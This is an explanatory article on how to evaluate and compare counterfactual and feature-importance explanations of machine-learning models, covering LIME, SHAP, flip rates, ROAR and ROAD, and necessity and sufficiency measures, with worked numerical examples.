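# Measuring and comparing counterfactual and feature-importance explanations of machine-learning models

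## Two kinds of explanation and why scoring them is hard

Explainable AI studies methods for showing people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Many models, especially deep neural networks, have too many interacting parameters for anyone to follow the computation by reading it, so researchers look for simpler explanations of single outputs. Two kinds are common. A feature-importance explanation, or attribution, gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. For a rejected loan applicant, this might be a chart that ranks income highest. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually close to the original, for which the output would be different. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a rejected applicant would have received the loan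 with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected measures for evaluating such explanations from 362 publications, sorted them into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Comparing an attribution with a counterfactual is harder still, because the two explain different things. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, writes that counterfactuals address what would need to change for the decision to be different, while other popular explanations address why the model made its decision.

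### Score and decision

Most classifiers assign an input to a class in two steps. The model first computes a numerical score, such as the probability that a borrower will default, and a threshold then turns the score into a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that explaining the score and explaining the decision are different tasks, partly because the threshold often comes from outside the model. For example, a lender may extend credit to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is also high.

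*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) uses a model small enough to check by hand. It has two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. The score is 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2, and the decision is "yes" when the score is at least 0.5. The input to explain is (1, 1), which scores 0.55, so the decision is "yes".

### Feature importance: LIME and SHAP

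LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a linear model that people can read. The procedure makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random subsets of its components (words in a text, patches of an image), runs the model on every copy, and gives copies near the original more weight than distant ones. It then fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and the coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the linear model g that minimises

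L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and π gives the closeness weights. L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, which for text rules out any g that uses more than a set number of words. The fit only has to be good near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear fit.

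Anyone fitting a straight line near a point has to choose how wide a range to cover. Wachter and colleagues fitted several lines to a curve of one variable, centring them all on the same point but varying the range. Some sloped up and others sloped down, so a person asking whether a higher value would help gets opposite answers depending on a setting they never see. The two-feature model avoids this problem because its score is already a straight-line function. If switching a feature off means setting it to zero, an unpenalised fit gives coefficients of exactly 0.45 and 0.10.

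Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the features and the payoff is the score. The share of feature i, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S ranges over every set of features that excludes i, including the empty set. The quantity v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S, so the last bracket is the change in score from adding feature i to S. The fraction weights that change by the share of the n! possible orders of adding features in which the members of S come before i and all the others come after. There are |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! such orders. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from adding feature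 i, taken over all possible orders.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so v(S) depends on the rule used to replace missing features. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the known features. A cruder rule sets every missing feature to a fixed baseline.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the two-feature model scores 0 with no features, 0.45 with x1 alone, 0.10 with x2 alone and 0.55 with both. Adding x1 raises the score by 0.45 before x2 is added and by 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 after, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.10 for x2. The two values add up to 0.55, the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy, give absent features zero, and never give a feature a smaller value when its contribution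 grows from one model to another.

The uniqueness holds only for a fixed replacement rule. Suppose both features average 0.5 in the data and are independent. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, then gives 0.225 and 0.05, half the earlier values for the same model and input.

### Counterfactuals: the Wachter objective

Wachter and colleagues turn the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem. With x as the original input and x′ as the changed one, they look for the x′ that solves

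min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises any gap between the new score f(x′) and the target score y′. Without it, the best answer would be to leave the input unchanged. The second term, d, is the distance between the changed input and the original, and it keeps the search from accepting any input with the right score, however far away. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the score gap relative to distance. In practice, the search solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

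The counterfactual that the search finds depends heavily on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's absolute change by that feature's median absolute deviation (how far its values typically lie from their median) and adding up the results. A change then counts as large only if it is large for that feature, and the search tends to alter few features. To show why scaling matters, they use a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They asked what changes would lower the prediction for a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48 to the average. With unscaled squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the answer was an impossible grade average of −1.6. After they rescaled the features by their spread, the answer was a grade average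 of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

In the two-feature model, the score has to fall by just over 0.05 to turn the "yes" into a "no". Lowering either x1 to just under 0.889 or x2 to just under 0.5 is enough. If both features have the same spread, changing x1 gives the closer counterfactual, since the change is about 0.111 rather than 0.5. If x2 has more than 4.5 times the spread of x1, the order reverses under the rescaled distance. Under plain Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual lowers both features slightly, to just past (0.894, 0.976).

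### What each explanation claims

The Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.10 divide up a score, and the counterfactual at x1 = 0.88 is a point across a threshold. All are correct, and they don't compete because they explain different things.

Suppose the decision is "yes" whenever the score reaches 0.05 instead of 0.5. The Shapley values of the score stay the same because they don't depend on the threshold. But setting x1 to zero now leaves a score of 0.10, which is still a "yes", so x1 can no longer change the decision by itself, even though it has by far the larger importance. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the general point that a feature can have a large weight for the prediction and no effect on the decision.

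Computing Shapley values for the decision, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, only partly solves the problem. At the original threshold, again with a (0, 0) baseline, the decision is "yes" only if both features are present, and each gets 0.5. At the lower threshold either feature is enough, and each still gets 0.5. The attributions are the same in both cases, even though removing one feature flips the decision only in the first. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe the same problem from the applicant's side. Someone who learns that income and loan amount mattered most to a refusal still does not know whether changing one of them, or even both, would be enough to reverse it.

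Counterfactuals leave out just as much. The two-feature model gives the point (0.88, 1) a "no", but so would a model that scored 0.45·x1 + 0.1 and ignored x2. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision, and reading it that way could do harm. They call local linear fits and counterfactuals "generally incomparable", since a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the slope at their own data point.

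That verdict seems right for the raw outputs. But in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe that accuracy requires a definite claim, and that an attribution does not come with one. People can read it as a forecast of how the score will change, as a ranking, or, through its top entries, as a selected set of features. For example, the values 0.45 and 0.10 at the original threshold are exactly right as a forecast, since setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 0.45. They are also right as a ranking of effects on the score. But they are wrong as a claim that x1 is enough to keep the decision at "yes", because with x2 at zero the score is 0.45, which is below the threshold.

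A counterfactual has a clearer core claim, that the model gives a different output at this particular point, and one run of the model can check it. Validity, the share of explanations that pass this test, is a natural starting point for measurement. But an attribution has no validity without an added rule for turning its numbers into a changed input, such as "lower the top feature until the decision flips". Converting counterfactuals into importance scores also requires a rule. Mothilal and Tan count how often each feature changes across a set of counterfactuals. For the two single-feature counterfactuals above, this count gives x1 and x2 equal importance, far from 0.45 and 0.10. Any common scale therefore scores the added rule along with the explanation.

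### Why there is no answer key

Unlike a classifier's decisions, explanations have no labelled data that a tester can check them against. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, establishing the true explanation would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which the explanation was supposed to supply.

Human knowledge of the subject is an unreliable substitute for ground truth about the model. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label in the world from the features that influence the model, both of which people call ground truth. The two can differ greatly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words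 like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. An explanation that ranks "Posting" near the top describes the model correctly, even though the word has nothing to do with religion. A reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

The other approach is to experiment on the model by removing a feature and watching the output. Removing a feature means replacing its value, however, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that on real data the replacement can create an input unlike any in the dataset. The output then partly reflects how the model behaves on strange inputs. They compare the situation to judging a clustering algorithm without labels, where the evaluator has only internal criteria.

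Knowing the model completely would not remove the difficulty either. We know every detail of the two-feature model, yet its correct attributions include (0.45, 0.10), (0.225, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.5), depending on the replacement rule and on whether the target is the score or the decision. Scoring attributions against a correct answer therefore requires fixing the rule and the target as well as knowing the model.

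Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, where faithfulness means how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour for a given input. The sample is small and probably leans towards people who like these tools.

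### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the standard classification of evaluations, which groups them by how close each comes to real use.

- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people. A computer calculates some formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation puts people, usually not experts, on simplified tasks. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to differ.
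- **Application-grounded** evaluation tests explanations in the work they are for, for example with doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people should serve as the baseline.

Evaluations further down this list take far more resources, and researchers mostly use the ones near the top. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked a sample of 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim had considered computed stand-ins most appropriate after experiments with people had validated them, and left open which stand-ins predict success in which applications.

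Asking people to judge explanations is not necessarily a better test. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 respondents chose the best of several highlighted images, each meant to show why a network had recognised an animal. One method, ProtoPNet, came first with 1,045 ranking points, against 763 and 643 for the others. But the choices also correlated with the body parts that respondents had said they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. Such a vote may well measure how closely an explanation matches people's expectations, and the "Posting" classifier shows how far a model can depart from what people expect.

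### Two kinds of uncertainty

People may also want an explanation of how confident a model is in its output. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or class overlap in the data, as when two patients with identical records have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, typically because its training data included few similar cases. More data on similar cases reduces epistemic uncertainty, whereas overlapping classes may call for new features that separate them.

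A common way to tell them apart uses an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, and measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when p is one half. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard split:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + epistemic part

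Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction, and the members' average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between them is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, or how much knowing which member is right would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) applies the same split to any finite set of predicted distributions, using unweighted averages.

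Suppose one ensemble has two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two members that both predict 0.5. The averaged prediction is 0.5 in each case, so both ensembles have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. In the first, each member's prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits or so are epistemic uncertainty, which arises because the members disagree and which more data might reduce. In the second, the members agree and each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.

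Both kinds of explanation can target such a quantity instead of the score. An attribution would divide the 0.53 bits among the input features, and a counterfactual would be a nearby input on which the members agree. But the target itself is disputed. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) finds incoherencies in using average entropy and mutual information to measure the two uncertainties, and questions whether total uncertainty should be split into a sum.

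## Does the model's output change when the explanation is applied?

A counterfactual x′ for an input x is valid if the model's decision F(x′) differs from F(x) or, when there are several classes, if F(x′) is the class that the search was aiming for. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) turns this into a rate over many inputs:

flip rate = N(flipped) / N(total)

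N(total) is the number of inputs for which the method attempted a counterfactual, and N(flipped) is the number for which the decision changed. If a method finds valid counterfactuals for 70 of 100 inputs and returns nothing for the rest, its flip rate is 70%, but a tester who counted only the returned counterfactuals would report 100%.

### Turning a ranking into a changed input

An attribution doesn't include a modified input x′, so the tester has to construct one. The usual method is to rank the features from most to least important, replace the top k according to the replacement rule, and run the model. With k fixed in advance, this gives a flip rate. Alternatively, the tester can replace features one at a time in that order until the decision changes. The number of features replaced is the switching point, and a lower one suggests a better ranking.

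Flip rates and switching points don't measure how far the score moves. A deletion curve plots the score against the share of features removed, and a small area under the curve means the score fell early. An insertion curve starts with all features removed and restores them in order of importance, so a large area is better.

The two-feature model computes the score 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 and outputs "yes" when the score is at least 0.5. The input (1, 1) scores 0.55, so it gets a "yes". Setting x1 to 0 lowers the score to 0.10, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it to 0.45. Either change flips the decision, although the importances are 0.45 and 0.10. The switching point, which is the number of features removed before the decision flips, is therefore 1 whichever feature is removed first, and a ranking in the wrong order still gets the best possible result. The Shapley values of the decision, 0.5 for each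 feature, fit this result better than the Shapley values of the score.

The deletion curve separates the two rankings. Removing x1 first takes the score from 0.55 to 0.10 and then to 0, while removing x2 first takes it from 0.55 to 0.45 and then to 0. The areas under the curves, with straight lines between the points, are 0.1875 and 0.3625. But if the tester plots the decision instead of the score, both rankings give the same curve, with values 1, 0 and 0.

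The replacement rule matters just as much. Suppose removal means setting a feature to its average, 0.5. Replacing x1 gives 0.325, a "no", but replacing x2 gives 0.5, which is still a "yes". Only x1 flips the decision, and with (0.5, 0.5) as the baseline, the Shapley values of the decision become 1 and 0. Lowering one feature by 0.12 also flips the decision only for x1, since x1 then gives 0.496 and x2 gives 0.538. So the wrong ranking passes under one rule and fails under the other two, with the same model and input.

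### Large weights that leave the decision alone

Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed small cases in which the removal order misleads. In the first, three features all equal 1, removal sets them to 0, and the decision is "yes" if the score is at least 1. The score is

A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

which comes to 22. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so A3 ranks first. Yet A3 can never affect the decision. It adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is present, and either of those is already enough for a "yes". Someone who follows the ranking removes A3, then A1, then A2 before the decision flips, when removing A1 and A2 would have done.

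Computing Shapley values for the decision fixes this case, because A3 then gets 0, but it fails in another. With the score A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3, the decision's Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, even though removing A3 alone turns the "yes" into a "no". A3's value is 0 because adding it changes the decision to "yes" in some orders and to "no" in others, and these effects cancel out in the average.

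Fernández-Loría and colleagues found similar cancelling in realistic data. They simulated a charity's mailing system that multiplies the predicted probability of a donation by its predicted size. For one household, the average past gift had a negative SHAP value in the model of donation size, yet it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to send mail. Examples like this prove that the features with large weights aren't always the ones that flip the decision, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

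The two kinds of explanation have to agree in one situation. In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) computed Shapley values of the decision with counterfactuals as the replacement values. They compared these with a simple count that gives each of the c features changed in a counterfactual a share of 1/c. They proved that the two are identical if restoring any one or more of the changed features brings back the original decision. In that case, no flip test can distinguish between them.

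Counting changed features gives wrong importance scores when some of the changes don't affect the model's output. In one example, a counterfactual changes five features, one of which the model ignores, and the count assigns 1/5 to each. Shapley values assign 0 to the ignored feature and 7/12 to the only feature that flips the decision by itself.

### LIME-C and SHAP-C against a direct search

*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) makes the most direct comparison. Its data record, for example, which films a person has watched or which words a text contains. A counterfactual is a set of films or words whose removal changes the predicted class. Removing a feature always means setting it to zero. Trying every combination takes too long for most inputs. For a user who had watched 34 films, an exhaustive search took almost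 two hours to find that removing six of them would stop the model from predicting "male".

The researchers compared three shortcuts. SEDC, an existing algorithm, searches directly for a set of features whose removal changes the class. It tries removing each feature alone. If the class doesn't change, it takes the set whose removal has lowered the score the most, tries adding each remaining feature to it, and repeats. LIME-C and SHAP-C, which Ramon and colleagues introduced, compute an ordinary LIME or SHAP attribution, then remove features from the top of the ranking until the class changes.

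The test covered 13 data sets, ten of behaviour and three of text, with one linear and one nonlinear model for each. It used up to 300 inputs per data set, all from the class of interest, and allowed no explanation of more than 30 features. For the linear models there was little between the methods. They explained 99.0% (SEDC), 98.5% (LIME-C) and 97.2% (SHAP-C) of inputs on average, with the same median switching points on every data set. The nonlinear models separated them more:

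| Nonlinear models | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs explained, average of 13 data sets | 88.5% | 91.8% | 89.3% | – |
| Inputs explained, Facebook likes | 70.3% | 92.7% | 89.7% | – |
| Inputs explained, Libimseti | 77.0% | 81.7% | 72.3% | – |
| Median switching point, Facebook likes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Median switching point, Libimseti | 2 | 4.2 | 5 | 19 |

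LIME and SHAP rankings contain information about what flips a decision, since removing features at random took several times as many removals to flip one on the larger inputs. On three data sets where people had only a few active features, random removal worked about as well as any other method, so those data sets can't be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

It is less clear that LIME-C beats a direct search, because the results reflect computing limits as much as the kind of explanation. SEDC's failures came largely from a limit of 50 search steps. When no single removal changes the score, SEDC has to pick a feature arbitrarily, and a few bad picks can use up the limit. Ramon and colleagues also stopped it at the first explanation it found, which saved time but probably made some of its explanations longer. SHAP-C had a similar problem on a fraud data set, where it explained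 only 75% of inputs for the nonlinear model. Increasing its sample from 5,000 altered inputs to 7,000 raised this to as much as 100%.

Ramon and colleagues compared switching points only on inputs that all the methods managed to explain, so the comparison leaves out the cases where a method did worst.

A loan applicant needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature such as income, which can't simply be deleted like a film from a list. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a direction to the attribution. Its test takes the top k features that counted against the applicant and moves them together, in random proportions, until the decision flips. It then measures the total distance moved, in percentiles of the training data. The paper compares ordinary SHAP with a variant that takes its replacement values from the applicant's 100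 nearest neighbours with the opposite decision. On all three data sets, the applicants for whom the variant needed a shorter distance than ordinary SHAP outnumbered those for whom it needed a longer one.

But the variant moved each feature towards the average of those neighbours, while ordinary SHAP used one direction per feature for everybody, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome. Some of the gain may therefore come from better directions rather than better importance scores.

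Two more recent systems combine the two kinds of explanation. In *FitCF* (2025), an attribution method picks out a text's important words and a language model rewrites the text around them. Important words from an attribution of the classifier worked better than words picked by language models, but the number of worked examples in the prompt mattered more than naming the important words. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model revises a text repeatedly with feedback from an attribution. The paper compares this feedback with three controls: no feedback, random words, and the words that the attribution ranks lowest. If the lowest-ranked words led to as many flips as the highest-ranked ones, the flips would be due to the language model's skill at rewriting.

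### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Comparing flip rates fairly requires allowing the same number of changes for both kinds of explanation. Shanklin and colleagues describe a refused loan applicant whose short credit history and high credit use raise the risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so the top two reasons are delinquency and inquiries.

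Suppose the applicant is 6 points above the limit. With a budget of two changes, correcting the top two reasons in the Shapley ranking lowers the score by 5.5, which isn't enough, while a direct search would choose delinquency and credit history, which lower it by 7. With three changes, both methods remove the full 9.5 points. A single value of k, the number of changes allowed, can therefore favour either method, so it seems safer to report flip rates over a range. For features that vary by degree, the budget also has to limit the size of the changes, because setting income to zero and lowering it by 5% both count as changing one feature.

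A comparison of counterfactual and feature-importance explanations also needs to use the same replacement rule for both, because the rule can change the explanation. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show this with a loan that a simulated lender refused. If removing a feature means replacing it with the average, the loan amount alone explains the refusal, since it was $16,122 above average and replacing it flips the decision. They then replaced each feature with a value predicted from the applicant's other features, using data on approved applicants. The loan amount was only $123 higher than predicted, and the only counterfactual explanation was that income was $32,568 lower than predicted. When they compared counterfactuals with SHAP, they used averages for both, so the replacement rule could not have caused the differences.

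The last thing to match is the target output. LIME-C and SHAP-C rank features by their effect on the score, but the test measures whether removing those features changes the decision. A feature like A3 can rank high because it strongly affects the score, even if removing it doesn't help change the decision. Testers should compute attributions for the decision if they want to know whether attributions are worse at explaining decisions, but they can reasonably keep the usual attributions if they want to know whether those help people reverse decisions.

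### A criterion that counterfactual methods optimise

Counterfactual methods search for an input that flips the decision, so a high flip rate is partly a result of their design. *FitCF*, for instance, checks whether its first rewrites change the label before using them as examples for the language model. When the researchers removed this check, flip rates fell on both data sets.

The objection is strongest against tests that compare a finished counterfactual with the top k features of an attribution, because only the counterfactual has already been checked against the model to see whether it flips the decision. It is weaker against Ramon and colleagues' comparison, because LIME-C and SHAP-C also keep changing features until the decision flips, though in a fixed order. The methods can still differ in how often they fail and how many features they need, and neither result is guaranteed.

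When counterfactuals are evaluated on their own, validity works better as a minimum requirement than as a score. An invalid counterfactual is a false statement about the model, but when methods nearly always produce valid ones, comparing their flip rates reveals little about which explanations are better.

A search can also satisfy the criterion by exploiting a quirk of one network, as adversarial examples do. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* therefore trains a second network to imitate the original, starting from different random weights, and counts how often the counterfactual crosses the decision boundary there as well. This is closer to a real test because the search didn't use the second network. However, the second network isn't the one that needs explaining. If the original model has a strange weakness, a counterfactual that exposes it is correct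 but would score worse on this check.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features can also change the output simply because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. This shows that most of the useful information had survived, and that the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

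A fall in accuracy to 0.5% means that the network changed its answer for more than 99% of the images it had classified correctly. Removing that many pixels at random would therefore give a nearly perfect flip rate, so a high flip rate for an explanation means little unless random removal has a clearly lower one.

#### Retraining: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, and the tester replaces a top-ranked share of them with the average colour. The tester then trains new networks on the altered images and measures how far their accuracy drops. Because the training images also contain the filler colour, a drop should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every method and level of removal. Three common methods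 (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the results from many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

Besides taking computing time, retraining means that the test no longer examines the model that the attribution explains. Suppose two features are exact copies and the original model uses only the first. An attribution that names the first is right, but the retrained model switches to the second and loses no accuracy, so the attribution appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the copies are gone.

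Hooker and colleagues show how much retraining matters using artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carry information about the label. They deliberately used a bad ranking that puts those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones. They count this as a success for ROAR.

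But the features in these data share a common source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 "useless" ones to subtract that noise from the other 4. The original model probably did depend on them, in which case ROAR's result was correct for the data but not for the model.

ROAR also doesn't help compare attributions with counterfactuals, because it gives one score for a whole data set and a newly trained network, while a counterfactual explains a single decision of the existing model.

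#### Better filler: ROAD

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows another flaw in retraining, which is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. For example, a classifier might be trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so the tester blanks out pixels on that side. The retrained network can then infer the class from the position of the blank patch, so accuracy stays high and the good attribution scores poorly.

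Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, I. If C is the class, M the map of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the removed region. The third can cancel the second, but it drops to zero when the missing pixels can be identified exactly from the image, as they can when they are filled with a flat, reserved colour.

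Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore makes the removed region hard to spot by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Rong and colleagues found that, with this filler, skipping retraining did not significantly change the results and saved up to 99% of the computation. It also means that the test uses the original model rather than a retrained one, so ROAD is better suited to questions about flips.

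However, its filler is specific to images because it relies on neighbouring pixels. For a loan application, the nearest equivalent is to predict a missing value from the other features, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues did. The problem is milder in Ramon and colleagues' data, because a user who has watched one film fewer is still an ordinary user.

#### A possible bias towards blurry maps

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an earlier result consistent with this. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better under ROAR than the paper's own method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. After its map was smoothed, the paper's method had a result similar to the other two.

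Blurring an importance map adds no information about the model, because anyone can compute the blurred map from the sharp one without running the model. Blurring may still improve a noisy ranking of pixels, just as averaging several noisy measurements often gives a better estimate. Scoring a blurred random map too would help to show whether smoothing recovers signal or the score simply favours blurred maps, since a random map has no signal to recover.

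## Necessity and sufficiency of the features an explanation names

Flip tests check whether changing the features that an explanation names would change the decision. Mothilal and Tan call this property necessity, and measure it alongside sufficiency, which is whether those features are enough to keep the decision the same whatever the rest of the input looks like. Both measures can be used to compare attributions with counterfactuals because each kind of explanation names a set of features: the top-ranked features for an attribution, and the features that change for a counterfactual.

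### From actual causes to two probabilities

Mothilal and Tan start from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of a single event. Here the event is the model's decision on one input, and the possible causes are the input's feature values. Mothilal and Tan assume that each feature can change without affecting the others.

A feature value is a *but-for cause* of the decision if changing it alone can change the decision. The condition for an *actual cause* is weaker, because other features may first be set to new values, as long as the decision stays the same until the feature in question is changed. Mothilal and Tan's example is a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs "yes" when 0.4·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.1·x3 is at least 0.5. If all three features are 1, the score is 0.6. Setting x1 to 0 lowers it to 0.2, so x1 is a but-for cause.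 Setting x2 to 0 lowers it only to 0.5, which is still a "yes", so x2 is only an actual cause. Setting it to 0 changes the decision if x3 is already 0. Beckers (2022) points out in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that actual causes, unlike counterfactual explanations, don't lead people to actions that would change the output under the same conditions.

Even a but-for cause can be insufficient. In the same model, x1 = 1 doesn't guarantee a "yes", because the score is only 0.4 when the other two features are 0. An ideal explanation would name features that are necessary and sufficient in every context, meaning every setting of the inputs under consideration. Few realistic models allow one, so Halpern's *partial explanations* record how often each condition holds:

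α = Pr(xⱼ = a is a cause of y* | xⱼ = a, y = y*)

β = Pr(y = y* | xⱼ ← a)

Here y* is the model's decision, a is the original value of xⱼ (a feature or set of features), and the arrow means setting xⱼ to that value. α measures necessity and β measures sufficiency. To connect α with counterfactuals, Mothilal and Tan count only but-for causes and keep the other features at their original values. With these restrictions, α is the share of changes to xⱼ alone that flip the decision.

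### The measures in small models

The earlier two-feature model has the score 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 and a threshold of 0.5, so the input (1, 1) gets a "yes". To measure a feature's necessity, we hold the other feature at 1, draw the named one uniformly from 0 to 1, and find the probability that the decision flips. It flips when x1 is below 0.889 or when x2 is below 0.5, so the necessity is 0.889 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. To measure sufficiency, we hold the named feature at 1, draw the other one uniformly, and find the probability that the decision stays "yes". This is 0.5 for x1 and 0.111 for x2.

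With only two features, x1 and x2, each feature's necessity is 1 minus the other's sufficiency, because varying x1 alone is the same as holding x2 alone fixed. Necessity is the fraction of these changes that flip the decision, and sufficiency is the fraction that leave it the same. With more features, the necessity of a set is 1 minus the sufficiency of all the remaining features together, as long as both calculations draw the changed values in the same way.

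It follows that with two features the more necessary one is always the more sufficient one too, but with three the measures can disagree. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a bank account and also has either a guarantor or a house to pledge. Among applicants, 95% have an account, 10% have a guarantor and 10% have a house, all independently. Take an applicant with all three. Losing the account would reverse the approval, so its necessity is 1, but its sufficiency is only 0.19, because 19% of people with an account have a guarantor or a house. Losing the guarantor would change nothing, because the applicant also has a house, so the guarantor's necessity is 0. Its sufficiency is 0.95, because 95% of people with a guarantor have an account and therefore get the loan.

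### Do counterfactuals track necessity, and LIME and SHAP sufficiency?

Mothilal and Tan argue that each kind of explanation captures one of the two measures. The features a counterfactual changes are but-for causes, because changing them alone flips the decision. They interpret LIME's coefficient for a yes-or-no feature as an estimate of the difference in β with and without the feature's original value. SHAP also measures whether a feature's value leads to the decision, averaging over settings of the other features.

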